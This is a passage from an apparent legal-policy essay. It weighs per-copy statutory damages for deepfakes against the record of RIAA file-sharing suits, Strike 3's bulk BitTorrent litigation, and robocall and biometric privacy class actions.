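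Joel Tenenbaum's case ended more definitely. In 2003, when he was a 20-year-old student, the companies demanded $3,500 and rejected his offer of $500. They sued him in 2007. At the 2009 trial he admitted on the stand that he had downloaded and shared the 30 songs at issue, so the jury decided only how much he owed and awarded $22,500 a song. Judge Gertner (2009), in *Sony BMG Music Entertainment, et al. v. Joel Tenenbaum*, entered judgment for the full $675,000, divided among four record companies according to how many of the songs each owned. She later cut the total to $67,500, but an appeals court reinstated the jury's figure, which survived a second appeal in June 2013.

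On November 5, 2015, Tenenbaum filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells what the debtor can spare and the court cancels most of the remaining debts. The docket from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Massachusetts, *Joel N. Tenenbaum* (2015), shows that the court classed it as a "no asset" case, meaning that creditors should expect nothing. The court granted the discharge on February 22, 2016, and closed the case eight days later. The docket lists no objection from a record company. His lawyer charged $1,800 and the filing fee was $335, so he cleared a $675,000 judgment for $2,135, about $1,400 less than the companies had first asked him to pay. They may have collected something from him between 2013 and 2015, but probably not much, since he had no assets by the end of that period.

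Twelve years of litigation were a punishment, as was a bankruptcy that stays on a credit record for years, but neither grew with the size of the award. The flat $5,000 per work in the NO FAKES Act would have made Thomas-Rasset's damages predictable, at $120,000 for 24 works, but they would still have been impossible to collect.

Bankruptcy may give deepfake defendants less relief than it gives file sharers. A debt for a "willful and malicious injury" can survive bankruptcy if the creditor proves that the debtor meant to do harm. That is hard to prove about a student who wanted free music, but much easier about a man who posted a fake nude video of his former girlfriend. She could then pursue his wages for years, if she could find a lawyer to do it.

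### How much sharing the suits prevented

Under the economic model, the suits should have had almost no effect. Pew estimated that more than 20 million Americans were still using file-sharing software six months after the suits began. If the companies collected from 30,000 of them over five years, each user's chance of having to pay was about one in 670, and at $3,500 each the expected liability was a little over $5 for the whole period. People sharing more than 1,000 songs faced a higher risk, though still a small one. But the first reactions were large, which suggests that people were responding to headlines and did not know the odds.

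Some of the early evidence is weaker than it looks. CNN (2003) reported that the number of households downloading music had fallen from 14.5 million to 10.4 million, based on the market research firm NPD's online panel of 40,000 people. The number of files downloaded also fell, from 852 million in April 2003 to 655 million in June. The RIAA announced its plan to sue users only in the last week of June, though headlines credited it with the decline. Its court victory over Verizon that spring may have worried some people, and the end of the college year may explain more. Panel members who kept downloading took slightly more files than before, 63 a month instead of 59, and Internet News' *RIAA's Subpoena Strategy is Chilling Downloads* quoted NPD's view that the legal threats had mostly affected light users.

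Pew's surveys are the best-known evidence that the campaign worked. In the spring of 2003, 29 percent of American internet users said they downloaded music. In November and December, after the first suits, 14 percent of the 1,358 users Pew surveyed said they did. The share who said they had downloaded on an average day fell from 4 percent to 1 percent. Law Journal Newsletters' *RIAA sues more U.S. file sharers as study shows infringement in decline* (2004) reports that in a follow-up survey in early 2004, 38 percent of those still downloading said they downloaded less because of the suits. Three in five people who had never downloaded said the suits had put them off starting.

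Pew's respondents were describing their own conduct to a stranger by telephone, at a time when admitting to file sharing sounded like admitting to a $150,000 offence. Pew warned that some might be less willing to admit it. The survey also covered only adults, although teenagers were among the keenest file sharers. Pew's report included figures from comScore, which tracked the programs running on the computers of a consumer panel. Between November 2002 and November 2003 the number of people running Kazaa fell by 15 percent, and the falls for three rival programs ranged from 9 to 59 percent. The decline was therefore real, but for Kazaa, the biggest network, it was much less than half. By February 2004 reported downloading was rising again, partly because people had started to use legal shops like iTunes.

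For *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (2006), Bhattacharjee, Gopal, Lertwachara and Marsden wrote a program that recorded what Kazaa users were sharing each week from March 2003 to March 2004, so their results did not depend on people reporting their own behaviour honestly. They followed 2,056 people, chosen from the 6,000 most active users and balanced across musical genres, according to *Bhattacharjee, Gopal, Lertwachara and Marsden (2006b)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence, a database of copyright research. They compared behaviour before and after four events: the RIAA's announcement in June 2003, the first suits in September, the December ruling that stopped the clerk's subpoenas, and the first John Doe suits in January.

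Over the four events, most heavy sharers cut the number of files they offered, typically by more than 90 percent, and most lighter sharers cut theirs to about a third. Passages reprinted in Freezenet's *What Filesharing Studies Really Say* (2012) show that the decline was not steady. After the June announcement, people spent less time on the network but shared more files while they were there. After the December ruling, which made it harder to learn sharers' names, the number of files rose again and those who had stayed on the network used it more often. The sharers seem to have been responding to the chance of being identified, since the damages had not changed.

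This is the strongest evidence that threats of fixed damages can change what individuals do online, but it has three weaknesses. First, people picked for being unusually active tend to become less active anyway, and the study had no comparison group of similar people who were not threatened. Second, the researchers said they could not rule out that some sharers had moved to other networks, although they had some data from one rival, WinMX. Third, the tracking stopped five weeks after the last event, so the study cannot show whether the effect lasted.

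The lawsuits probably did not deter file sharing as a whole. Computer scientists at two University of California campuses measured traffic at two large internet carriers from 2002 to 2004 and concluded that peer-to-peer activity had not diminished. BigChampagne, whose figures the record labels themselves used, counted 8.9 million people on the networks at any one time in June 2005, a fifth more than a year earlier, and an average of 9.35 million in 2007. EFF collected these numbers to show that the suits had failed, but it did not mention that sharing might have grown even faster without them, as broadband was spreading quickly. Still, the number of sharers kept rising while the campaign doubled its number of targets, so a victim would not have seen the conduct decline.

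The two findings are consistent if many people stopped sharing but the songs stayed available. Bhattacharjee and his co-authors found that even after the cuts, the networks still offered a substantial supply of music. If 90 percent of the people sharing a hit song delete it, newcomers can still copy it from the remaining 10 percent. The same is true of a fake nude video, but a record company gains a little from each person who gives up and buys the song instead, while the victim gains rather little when nine in ten people stop sharing the video if anyone who searches for her name can still find it.

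### Sweden and France

Two European laws allow a cleaner test, because researchers could compare countries that had a new law with neighbours that did not. In April 2009 Sweden began letting copyright owners obtain court orders requiring internet providers to identify customers suspected of file sharing. Damages did not change, so the law affected only the chance of being identified. Adermon and Liang's *Piracy and Music Sales* (2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland. Over the first six months, Swedish internet traffic fell by 16 percent relative to its neighbours and music sales rose by 36 percent.

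Both numbers come from observed behaviour, and the fall in traffic understates the fall in file sharing, which was only part of the total. If file sharing made up half of all traffic, a 16 percent fall in the total would mean that nearly a third of the sharing had stopped. After six months, the effect had almost gone. Adermon and Liang thought this was probably because copyright owners brought few cases and the public noticed. The fear caused by the American lawsuits seems to have lasted about as long.

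Under France's 2009 law, usually known as Hadopi after the agency that ran it, a person whose connection turned up on a peer-to-peer network received up to two warnings and faced legal action only if the agency detected a third violation. Danaher, Smith, Telang and Chen, in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (2014), compared sales on Apple's iTunes store in France with those in five other European countries. French sales rose 22.5 percent for songs and 25 percent for albums relative to the others. The increase was larger for heavily pirated genres, such as rap, than for those seldom pirated, which makes it more likely that the law was the cause.

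The French rise began in the spring of 2009, during the debate over the bill, and the agency sent its first warning only in late 2010, so publicity again caused the early gain. The gain held up better than Sweden's, lasting into 2011, when warnings were reaching people in large numbers. But the study measured purchases, which don't show how much sharing stopped. Hadopi also covered only peer-to-peer networks, so a French music fan could avoid it by switching to an illegal streaming site or a download service. Some who switched may also have bought a few more songs.

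The French method has some appeal for a deepfake law. Warnings cost very little, so an agency can send enough of them that an ordinary sharer expects one, and a person who forwarded a clip thoughtlessly can stop before owing anything. The method would work much less well against a vengeful ex-boyfriend, because by the time he ignored the second warning, the video would have been widely available for weeks.

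### Harsh penalties and defiance

The awards against Thomas-Rasset and Tenenbaum may even have harmed the record companies. In experiments reported in *Norms and Enforcement* (2005) and *Copyright Backlash* (2011), Ben Depoorter and his colleagues found that the prospect of strict enforcement discouraged downloading, but that severe penalties also turned people against copyright law, especially frequent downloaders. On this account, a threat that seems unjust makes people less willing to obey the law when nobody is watching, so once enforcement slackens they are less restrained than before.

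These experiments measure attitudes and short-term choices, so they cannot settle whether the real campaign made more people share files. Sharing recovered quickly in both America and Sweden, which is consistent with the experiments, but people could also have resumed sharing without any resentment, simply because they realized they were unlikely to be sued. The clearest sign of a backlash came from the two trial judges, who both implored Congress to change the law. Davis thought it "a farce" to treat a single mother on Kazaa like a financial firm that infringes for profit.

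How far this carries over to deepfakes depends on what people think of the underlying act. Millions of Americans saw little wrong with copying a song. Far fewer would defend spreading a fake nude video of a classmate, so a heavy penalty for the person who made it is unlikely to win him much sympathy. But jurors and judges might balk, as Davis did, at making a nineteen-year-old pay $200,000 for forwarding it to 40 group chats, and a ruinous judgment could easily make him a martyr on forums where people trade such videos.

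### What each kind of sharer stands to gain

Music sharing was in some ways easy to deter. Downloading a song saved about a dollar, the price on iTunes, while leaving a folder open to others earned the owner nothing. The record companies sued over the open folder, so a Kazaa user could remove nearly all the legal risk by closing it and still go on downloading, losing only the sense of having contributed. The cuts of more than 90 percent that Bhattacharjee et al. recorded are what one would expect when people could protect themselves so easily. Those who wanted to stop altogether could buy songs legally instead.

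A stranger who forwards a fake video out of boredom resembles that Kazaa user, and a well-publicised threat might well make him stop for a while. If he is cautious, he will move to a private chat, as some music fans moved to encrypted networks and closed circles of friends when the lawsuits began. That would at least slow the spread, which would help the victim in the first days.

People who spread deepfakes for money or revenge are harder to deter than file sharers. A boy who makes pictures of girls at his school to impress his friends may be too, since each share wins him more admiration. The $3,500 that frightened parents into policing the family computer is a weak deterrent against any of these motives. The studies of file sharing included nobody like these people, so they provide little evidence about whether a larger sum would work.

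The record companies could also use publicity in a way that deepfake victims cannot. They were few, rich and constantly in the news, and the publicity around their early threats did more to deter file sharers than the money they collected. A deepfake victim will usually sue only once, and she may well use a pseudonym and ask the court to seal the evidence, because news coverage of the case leads more people to look for the video.

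## Strike 3 Holdings and the business of suing anonymous downloaders

The record companies lost money on their lawsuits. *Shedding Light on Copyright Trolls* (DeBriyn, 2012) used five years of the RIAA's tax returns to total about $90 million in legal fees and $2.5 million recovered from anti-piracy work. The labels accepted the losses because they wanted to scare customers into buying music again. From 2010, other copyright owners began suing file sharers to make money. Critics call these plaintiffs copyright trolls, meaning that they sue in bulk to collect settlements rather than to stop infringement or win at trial.

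The largest company that sues anonymous downloaders today is Strike 3 Holdings, which makes pornographic films under brands such as Vixen and Tushy. Fixed damages for deepfakes might attract similar plaintiffs. That would harm anyone they wrongly accused, but a business that sues thousands of strangers a year can also do far more than a single victim to raise the chance that people who spread deepfakes have to pay.

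### How a case runs

Strike 3 looks for people on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users pass on pieces of a film to others as they download it. Users can see one another's IP addresses, so a company can see for itself which addresses are sharing its films. *Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. John Doe* (Rao, 2020), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., describes the next steps. An investigator's software records which address shared which film and when. Strike 3 looks up roughly where the address is and files a John Doe suit in that district. Parties to a lawsuit normally have to confer before either can demand information, so Strike 3 asks the judge for early permission to subpoena the internet provider. The provider then looks up the customer's name.

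Strike 3 usually offers to settle at this point. TorrentFreak's *Strike 3’s Piracy Litigation Campaign Broke More Records in 2025* (2025) puts the typical price at several thousand dollars. Defence lawyers in San Francisco gave Bay City News a higher range, $10,000 to $15,000, according to Local News Matters. Fighting the case can cost much more. TorrentFreak's *‘Copyright Troll’ Has Already Filed Over 1,000 Piracy Lawsuits This Year* (2022) reported that a retired policeman whom Strike 3 had wrongly accused won $47,777 in legal fees and costs. An innocent person with the same bill and no prospect of recovering it would save more than $30,000 by settling for $15,000.

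Settling also keeps the defendant's name out of public court records. Steve Vondran, a lawyer who has handled close to 500 of these cases, told Bay City News that clients with good jobs at prominent companies pay out of shame, "even sometimes when they think they haven't done anything".

Strike 3 filed 4,088 suits in 2025, its most in any year, and 2,775 of them, or 68 percent, had already closed when TorrentFreak did its count. It has filed more than 20,000 since 2017 and accounts for more than half of American copyright suits in recent years. Only partial counts exist for 2026 because TorrentFreak tends to publish its annual totals at the very end of the year. Russell Firm's *Strike 3 Holdings Files Over 100 New Copyright Infringement Suits Nationwide* (2026) covers suits from April 15 to 17, and the firm reported more than 100 further suits by April 24 and another 70 in late April and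 early May. That is about 90 a week, compared with 79 a week in 2025, but three weeks are too few to reliably predict the full year.

Some lawyers estimate that the suits bring in $15 million to $20 million a year, according to Courthouse News' *Porno pirates are thrust of copyright debate* (2025). Strike 3 has never confirmed a figure. At $405 per case, its federal filing fees for 2025 came to about $1.7 million.

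### The Hurt Locker, Prenda Law and Malibu Media

The producers of *The Hurt Locker*, which won the Oscar for best picture in 2010, tried a cheaper version by suing 5,000 unnamed people in a single case. They later raised the number to 24,595. One of their lawyers called this "creating a revenue stream", according to TorrentFreak's *Lawsuits Continue to Put U.S. BitTorrent Pirates in a Financial Hurt Locker* (2025). The producers identified 3,970 of the first 5,000 people and asked for about $2,900 each. Judges later stopped plaintiffs from joining large numbers of strangers in one suit, so plaintiffs now pay a separate filing fee for each target.

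Prenda Law, a Chicago firm, used the model to commit fraud. Two lawyers behind it, Paul Hansmeier and John Steele, uploaded pornographic films to file-sharing sites, sued people who downloaded them, and hid their stake in the cases behind sham companies. The scheme brought in about $6 million. Both men pleaded guilty to fraud and money-laundering conspiracies, and in 2019 a federal judge sentenced Hansmeier to 14 years in prison and Steele to five. ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm takes on porn infringement* reported that the large law firm Fox Rothschild was careful to distance itself from Prenda when it took on Strike 3's cases.

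Malibu Media, another pornography producer, dominated this litigation in the years in between. Sag and Haskell (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts of Copyright Trolling*, measured the share of federal copyright suits filed against John Does, nearly all of them over file sharing.

| Year | John Doe suits | Other copyright suits | John Doe share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 77 | 1,906 | 4% |
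| 2011 | 452 | 1,896 | 19% |
| 2012 | 1,401 | 1,829 | 43% |
| 2013 | 1,776 | 2,057 | 46% |
| 2014 | 2,204 | 2,068 | 52% |
| 2015 | 2,930 | 2,149 | 58% |
| 2016 | 1,362 | 2,319 | 37% |

Malibu filed 2,646, or 62 percent, of the John Doe suits brought in 2015 and 2016. Filings dipped in 2016 after it lost a case that February. Sag and Haskell estimate that hundreds of thousands of American households have received a demand letter from such plaintiffs.

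The legal scholars Balganesh and Gelbach criticized Sag's earlier figures, arguing that Malibu accounted for much of the pattern and hardly fit any plausible definition of a troll. They also accused him of confusing cases with defendants. This matters for the table because the *Hurt Locker* suit counted as one case, but its 24,595 defendants would be sued in thousands of separate cases today. Some of the growth in cases therefore comes from judges breaking up mass suits, and the number of people sued may have grown much less.

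### A threat of $150,000 a film

A person who downloads one of Strike 3's films costs it, at most, the price of a subscription. Statutory damages make the claim large enough to be worth suing over. In the case Rao decided, investigators had caught one IP address sharing films 22 times over about a year. If those were 22 different films, statutory damages would range from $16,500 to $3.3 million. Strike 3 is also suing Meta, which it accuses of downloading 2,973 films to train AI models. At $150,000 per film, that claim comes to about $446 million.

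The $150,000 maximum applies only to wilful infringement, which courts seldom find. *Copyright Enforcement in the Digital Age* (Depoorter, 2019) examines a random sample of 957 of the 17,119 copyright cases filed between 2005 and 2008. Plaintiffs alleged wilful infringement in 81 percent of the sampled cases, including every file-sharing case. Of the 281 cases that ended with damages for the plaintiff, only 8, or 2.8 percent, ended with damages for wilful infringement. Depoorter concludes that many plaintiffs exaggerate their claims to frighten defendants into settling.

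His figures overstate the gap somewhat. In 115 of the 281 cases the parties agreed on damages, so no court had to decide whether the infringement was wilful. Leaving those cases out raises the share to about 5 percent. The worst infringers may also have settled early, which Depoorter admits he cannot rule out, but a great many would have had to do so to close the gap between 5 percent and 81 percent.

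The awards that Brady and colleagues collected from contested cases show a similar pattern. Even where the court found wilful infringement, the median was $10,000 per work, a fifteenth of the maximum. A defendant cannot count on the median, though, because the middle half of these awards ranged from $3,000 to $60,000. Brady and colleagues note that plaintiffs often use this uncertainty to raise settlement amounts.

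They left out 2,701 default judgments, almost ten for every contested award. Recent defaults in Strike 3's cases include $97,500, $86,250, $26,250 and $24,000. All four are multiples of $750, the statutory minimum per film, which suggests that the courts applied that minimum. Even at that rate, someone who downloaded 130 films and ignored the court papers would owe $97,500.

### Who was using the connection

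Strike 3 and its predecessors faced the same problem as the RIAA, which was that the customer who pays for an internet connection may not be the person who used it. The owners of *The Cobbler*, a 2015 Adam Sandler film, traced a pirated copy to Thomas Gonzales's connection, which served an adult care home, so residents and visitors might have used it too. In 2018 a federal appeals court on the West Coast held that a plaintiff cannot sue someone for infringement merely because he is the registered customer. The court reasoned that many people and devices may be able to use the same connection, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez* (2018). The film's owners also had to pay Gonzales's legal fees, according to AIPLA's *IP Address Alone Is Insufficient for Copyright Claim* (2018).

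Most companies that sued BitTorrent users gave up after such rulings. Strike 3 instead began collecting more evidence, including its targets' social media posts and data from Google and Netflix. Rao's court accepted that someone who shares films from one IP address 22 times in a year probably has long-term access to it, which makes the subscriber a plausible suspect but doesn't prove that they shared the films.

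A single share of a deepfake would leave one record, with no year-long pattern to help identify the sharer. On social media, though, the platform may have an email address, a phone number and old posts that reveal who uses the account. Mistaken identity would be most likely for videos shared over BitTorrent or from throwaway accounts, where the IP address may be the only lead.

### The case for suing in bulk

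Justin Hughes, a law professor in Los Angeles, told Courthouse News that it is unfair to call Strike 3 a troll for having weak evidence when it sends a demand letter. He said that no plaintiff has enough evidence for trial at that stage, and that the court process is for gathering it. Rao wrote that copyright protection does not depend on the owner's "popularity or perceived respectability".

Without statutory damages, hardly anyone could afford to sue over one download. Depoorter, though critical of exaggerated claims, grants that independent photographers and designers rely on them to take on large companies. Bulk plaintiffs also identify strangers, which individual victims find hardest. The *Hurt Locker* producers identified 79 percent of their first 5,000 targets. Van der Sar reported in *Adult Film Producer Unmasks Prolific ‘John Doe’ Torrent Pirate as Meta Executive* that Strike 3 sued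 the customer behind a home connection in California in March 2026 and that, by its account, the provider's records led to a Meta executive. Strike 3 had logged nearly 20,000 files at his address, some of which it described as AI-generated pornography.

In the deterrence model, a business like Strike 3's deters downloading better than a $675,000 judgment that ends in bankruptcy, because it raises the chance of having to pay and charges sums that ordinary people can afford. Its weakness is that it can accuse the wrong people. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks Strike 3's error rate is too high, and nobody outside the company can measure it because the settlements are confidential. If an innocent customer is as likely to receive a letter as the flatmate who did the downloading, the flatmate gains much less by stopping than the model assumes.

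### Deepfake claims as a business

Strike 3's leverage comes from multiplying a fixed sum by many films. Under the NO FAKES Act, a bulk plaintiff would have less to multiply, because an individual who shared one fake video would owe a flat $5,000 plus the plaintiff's legal fees. The plaintiff might still profit from demanding $3,000, but it could not threaten to sue for millions. Charging individuals per copy would make large threats possible again. The man who sent the video to 40 group chats would get a letter claiming $200,000, and he would probably pay whatever he could borrow to settle.

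The business also needs a supply of claims. Strike 3 owns its films and registered 361 new titles in 2024, whereas a private victim has a claim over only one or a few videos. She could hire a firm to trace sharers in return for part of the proceeds. If one in ten of the 5,000 resharers in the example paid $1,000, she and the firm would have $500,000 to divide.

Celebrities would make better clients because many fakes of them circulate. The NO FAKES Act would let licence holders sue, so a company could collect the rights to many celebrities' likenesses, as long as the licences covered real uses such as advertising. The existing federal law on intimate images gives the claim to the person depicted, so such a company would have nothing to license.

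The NO FAKES Act's fee rules would favour plaintiffs more than copyright's do. In a copyright case, a judge may order either side to pay the winner's legal fees, which is how Gonzales and the policeman recovered theirs. Under the NO FAKES Act, a plaintiff who accused the wrong flatmate by honest mistake would not have to pay his fees, so settling would make sense for more innocent people.

The shame would be greater too. Being publicly linked to commercial pornography is embarrassing, but being publicly accused of spreading a fake nude video of a colleague could end someone's career, and the conduct may be a crime. Both guilty and innocent people would pay more to keep such a claim quiet. Lawmakers want the guilty to feel that pressure, but a demand letter puts it on people before anyone has checked whether they are guilty.

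Suing people who share deepfakes would be harder in some ways than suing downloaders. On social media, only the platform can see its users' IP addresses, so a plaintiff would often need to subpoena both the platform and the internet provider. Copyright law also holds downloaders liable even if they did not know they were infringing, whereas under the NO FAKES Act an unsuspecting resharer could escape liability by promptly deleting the video after receiving a demand letter.

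### Safeguards

A judge now has to approve each of Strike 3's early subpoenas. In 2018 Judge Royce Lamberth of Washington refused one. He thought the risk of naming an innocent person was too serious when the films were so explicit, and wrote that Strike 3 treated his court "not as a citadel of justice, but as an ATM" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *This porn company makes millions by shaming porn consumers*, 2023). Rao's court overturned the decision, holding that a film's content has no bearing on whether its owner may learn who shared it, and that a defendant's possible embarrassment is no reason to refuse a subpoena.

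Judges must still check that the request is relevant and proportionate, and they can refuse plaintiffs who have no realistic chance of suing the people they want to identify. In 2014 the same court stopped AF Holdings, a company tied to Prenda, from unmasking hundreds of people with no apparent link to Washington. This kind of review catches crude attempts to collect names but lets through a well-drafted suit against an innocent customer. A stricter approach does affect the business. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Porn Company Strikes Back*, Strike 3's filings almost stopped while judges were refusing early subpoenas and picked up again after the 2020 rulings.

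The clerk's subpoena in the NO FAKES Act would remove even the lighter check. Capstone Studios, a film company, used the equivalent in copyright law to seek the names of 29 customers of the internet provider Cox. A judge examined the request only after one customer wrote that he had not downloaded the film and that his Wi-Fi was unsecured, as Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *In re Subpoena Internet Subscribers of Cox Communications, LLC* (2025) recounts. The appeals court then ruled against Capstone on the same ground as the Verizon decision of 2003. Other customers in that position may not object.

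A deepfake law could require platforms to preserve their records as soon as they receive a notice, but to release a name only after a judge has read the claim and the account holder has had a chance to respond. The delay need not be long. In the Meta executive's case, Strike 3 sued in March and had permission for its subpoena in April. The judge in that case also barred public disclosure of the name. If courts routinely kept names private until judgment, innocent people could fight claims without being shamed, and plaintiffs would lose much of their power to extract money from them.

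Penalties for bad claims, like damages for infringement, deter little if courts rarely impose them. An award of $47,777 is worth several settlements, but if one suit in a thousand ends that way, it adds an average of only $48 to the cost of each suit. Plaintiffs can also drop a weak case before they lose it. In 2026 somebody sued six private file-sharing sites in the name of a filmmaker, who swore that he had nothing to do with it. The plaintiff claimed to be another man of the same name, then withdrew the suit. Van der Sar reports in *Accused Impostor in Private Tracker Lawsuit Driven by Revenge, Defense Says* that the judge kept the question of sanctions open. In November the plaintiff failed to appear at the hearing meant to establish who he was. The defence suspects that he is a user whom one of the sites had banned. A stalker could similarly sue over a deepfake under a false name and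 use a subpoena to find out where someone lives, so courts should confirm a plaintiff's identity before they release anyone else's.

Making plaintiffs sue people one at a time has driven smaller companies out of the business of suing downloaders. The same requirement would hurt deepfake victims more than it hurts companies, since separate suits against 100 sharers would cost a victim $40,500 in filing fees before she collected anything. A small claims tribunal is an alternative. Congress created one for copyright in 2020, the Copyright Claims Board, which can award up to $30,000 per case. The accused can opt out and insist on a regular court. Trendacosta (2026), in *A New Tactic for Copyright Trolls Emerges*, calls the board a "pseudo-court". A similar board for deepfakes would spare victims most of the legal costs, but the sharers with the most to hide would opt out.

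Another safeguard is to forbid people to sell their claims. In the 1870s an Englishman named Harry Wall bought up unenforced performance rights in music and demanded the fixed penalty of 40 shillings from people who performed it. Parliament ended his business mainly through an 1888 act that let judges award less than 40 shillings. A ban on sales would have stopped Wall, but it would not stop Strike 3 and Malibu, which made the films they sued over. The ban would work better for deepfakes, because only famous victims have hundreds of claims of their own. The bill's sponsors would have to stop licence holders from suing over intimate fakes, but performers would lose little, since they could still sue for themselves.

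### Rising filings and deterrence

Strike 3 filed 2,788 suits in 2022 (TorrentFreak, *Strike 3 Filed a Record Number of Piracy Lawsuits This Year*, 2022), 3,465 in 2023 (TorrentFreak, *‘Strike 3’ Files Record Number of Piracy Lawsuits in 2023*, 2023), 3,932 in 2024 and 4,088 in 2025. If the suits were driving people off BitTorrent, one might expect the company to have fewer people to sue by now.

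The number of suits filed does not show whether sharing has fallen, because it depends on how many people Strike 3 thinks it worthwhile to sue. Around 2018 the company was sending internet providers about 50,000 infringement notices a month, or 600,000 a year. TorrentFreak counted 2,094 suits that year, or roughly one for every 290 notices. Many notices must have concerned the same people, but sharing could still have halved and left the company with enough people to sue. Strike 3 also releases more films each year, which gives it more to sue over.

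The way Strike 3's business works is better evidence that its lawsuits deter few people who have not been sued. The RIAA announced each round of lawsuits to the press, while Strike 3's settlements are confidential and its cases rarely make the news. Someone who has paid $10,000 has good reason to stop, but other downloaders are unlikely to hear about it. Strike 3 says that it sues only "extreme infringers" and wants to reduce piracy. It also depends on continued infringement for its settlements, so it would lose income if publicity frightened all infringers away.

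Most online piracy now takes place on streaming sites, but TorrentFreak explains that BitTorrent users remain the main targets because they are easy to track. A settlement business built on deepfakes would also pursue the people who are easiest to track, such as a man with a steady job who forwarded the clip under his own name, and leave alone the anonymous account that posted it first. Casual resharers, who are the easiest to deter anyway, would be more likely to have to pay, but the risk would barely change for the person who made the video.

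## Robocalls and face scans: when every instance adds to the bill

Copyright awards multiply with the number of works infringed. Two other American laws have multiplied awards, one by the number of automated phone calls and the other by the number of fingerprint or face scans. Most of those sued are companies, so these laws show how per-copy damages affect defendants who have money to lose.

### $500 a call

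The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids automated or recorded calls to people who have not agreed to them. Anyone who receives one can sue for their actual loss or $500 a call, whichever is greater, and a court can triple the $500 if the caller broke the law wilfully. Hardly anybody would sue over one call, but in a class action one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, and Congress put no limit on the total damages.

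ViSalus, which sold weight-loss products through a network of members, tried to win back former members with recorded offers, using a system that could place tens of thousands of calls at the push of a button. Lori Wakefield, a former member, sued in 2015. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury found in 2019 that the company had made 1,850,440 unlawful calls, which at $500 each came to $925,220,000. Tripling the damages would have brought the total to almost $2.8 billion.

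The violation was partly a matter of paperwork. The people ViSalus called had given it their phone numbers, but it had not made the written disclosure that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had required since 2013. The FCC excused the company from that rule nearly two months after the verdict, but the waiver did not help because ViSalus had already told the trial court that it would not argue that people had consented.

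### $1,000 a scan

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. A victim can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if those are higher.

The hamburger chain White Castle had its employees scan their fingerprints at work. When one of them, Latrina Cothron, sued, the company argued that her claim had begun with her first scan in 2008 and had expired. According to Inside Class Actions, she replied that every scan up to 2018 was a new violation. The Duke of Brunswick had won with the same argument in 1849, and the Illinois Supreme Court accepted it in 2023 by four votes to three. White Castle estimated that with as many as 9,500 workers scanning several times a shift, it could owe more than $17 billion, or about $1.8 million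 a worker.

According to Password Protected's *Seventh Circuit Delivers Major Win for Businesses* (2026), the court said that judges had discretion over damages and "respectfully" suggested that the legislature clarify its intent. The legislature did so in August 2024, and a person can now recover at most once when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from them by the same method. A similar limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. White Castle settled that year for about $9.4 million, roughly $1,000 a worker.

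The amendment did not specify whether it covered pending lawsuits, and federal trial judges disagreed. On April 1, 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Co.*, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois held that the limit applies to pending cases. It reasoned that the legislature had changed only what a winner can collect, not companies' duties, and that Illinois courts apply such changes to existing lawsuits. One plaintiff, a truck driver, had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan he could have claimed $7.5 million, but under the amendment he can claim $5,000 in total.

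State courts could still decide otherwise, since the Illinois Supreme Court has the last word on Illinois law. Duffy, Ortiz and Moore (2026) also point out in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* that the limit does not expressly cover the law's rules on destroying data, securing it or profiting from it. Someone whose employer scans both face and fingerprint may be able to recover damages for each.

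Even with one recovery per person, the total can be very large. A class action over face scans in Apple's Photos app could cost the company up to $32.5 billion, according to Young (2026) in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*. That equals $5,000 each for 6.5 million people.

*Clay* also separated the question of when the time limit for suing starts from the question of how many payments are owed, which the Duke of Brunswick's case had treated as one. Each scan can still start a new time limit, even though 1,500 scans lead to one payment. A deepfake law could treat reposts the same way, so that a victim could sue someone who revived an old video but could not collect again for copies that person had already paid for.

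### How large a total the Constitution allows

The Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process of law, and courts have read this as a limit on damages. The rule for damages set by statute comes from *St. Louis, Iron Mountain and Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919). A railway in Arkansas had overcharged two passengers by 66 cents each. State law allowed awards of between $50 and $300, and each passenger won $75, more than a hundred times the loss. The Supreme Court upheld the awards, saying that a statutory penalty is unconstitutional only if it is so severe as to be "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable", and that judges should consider the public interest and the "numberless opportunities" for committing the offence.

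*Williams* therefore allows a penalty far above the victim's loss. It left open whether a court should judge the penalty for each violation or the total, because each passenger had only one small award. If only the penalty for each violation counts, $500 for an illegal call is plainly acceptable, and so is $500 for each of two million calls. The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits to Congress's Statutory Damages Authority* (2022) notes that the Supreme Court has never settled the question and that some appeals courts have suggested only the penalty for each violation matters.

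Two appeals courts have ruled the other way in robocall cases. In 2019 the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and other midwestern states, considered about 3.2 million recorded calls made in one week to promote a film. At the $500 rate, damages came to $1.6 billion. The trial judge had cut this to $32 million, or $10 a call, and the appeals court upheld the reduction.

In *Wakefield* the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, sent the $925 million award back to the trial judge to reconsider. It reasoned that each $500 is part compensation, part deterrence and part punishment, but that over enough calls the total becomes almost entirely punishment. It listed seven factors for judges to weigh, including the amount each plaintiff would get, the total, how blameworthy the defendant was, and whether the violation was substantive or technical. But it stressed that a total should be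 struck down "only very rarely" when the amount per call is lawful, because Congress could have capped the total and chose not to.

The trial judge then avoided the question by ordering the lawyers, in February 2024, to notify the people who had been called and invite them to claim. If 15 percent or fewer did so, as is typical, he thought the award would probably raise no constitutional problem, and the unclaimed money might go back to ViSalus. Klotz (2024), in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*, complains that the judge never explained why 15 percent, or $139 million, would be acceptable. Paying only that much would also lower the average price of an illegal call from $500 to $75.

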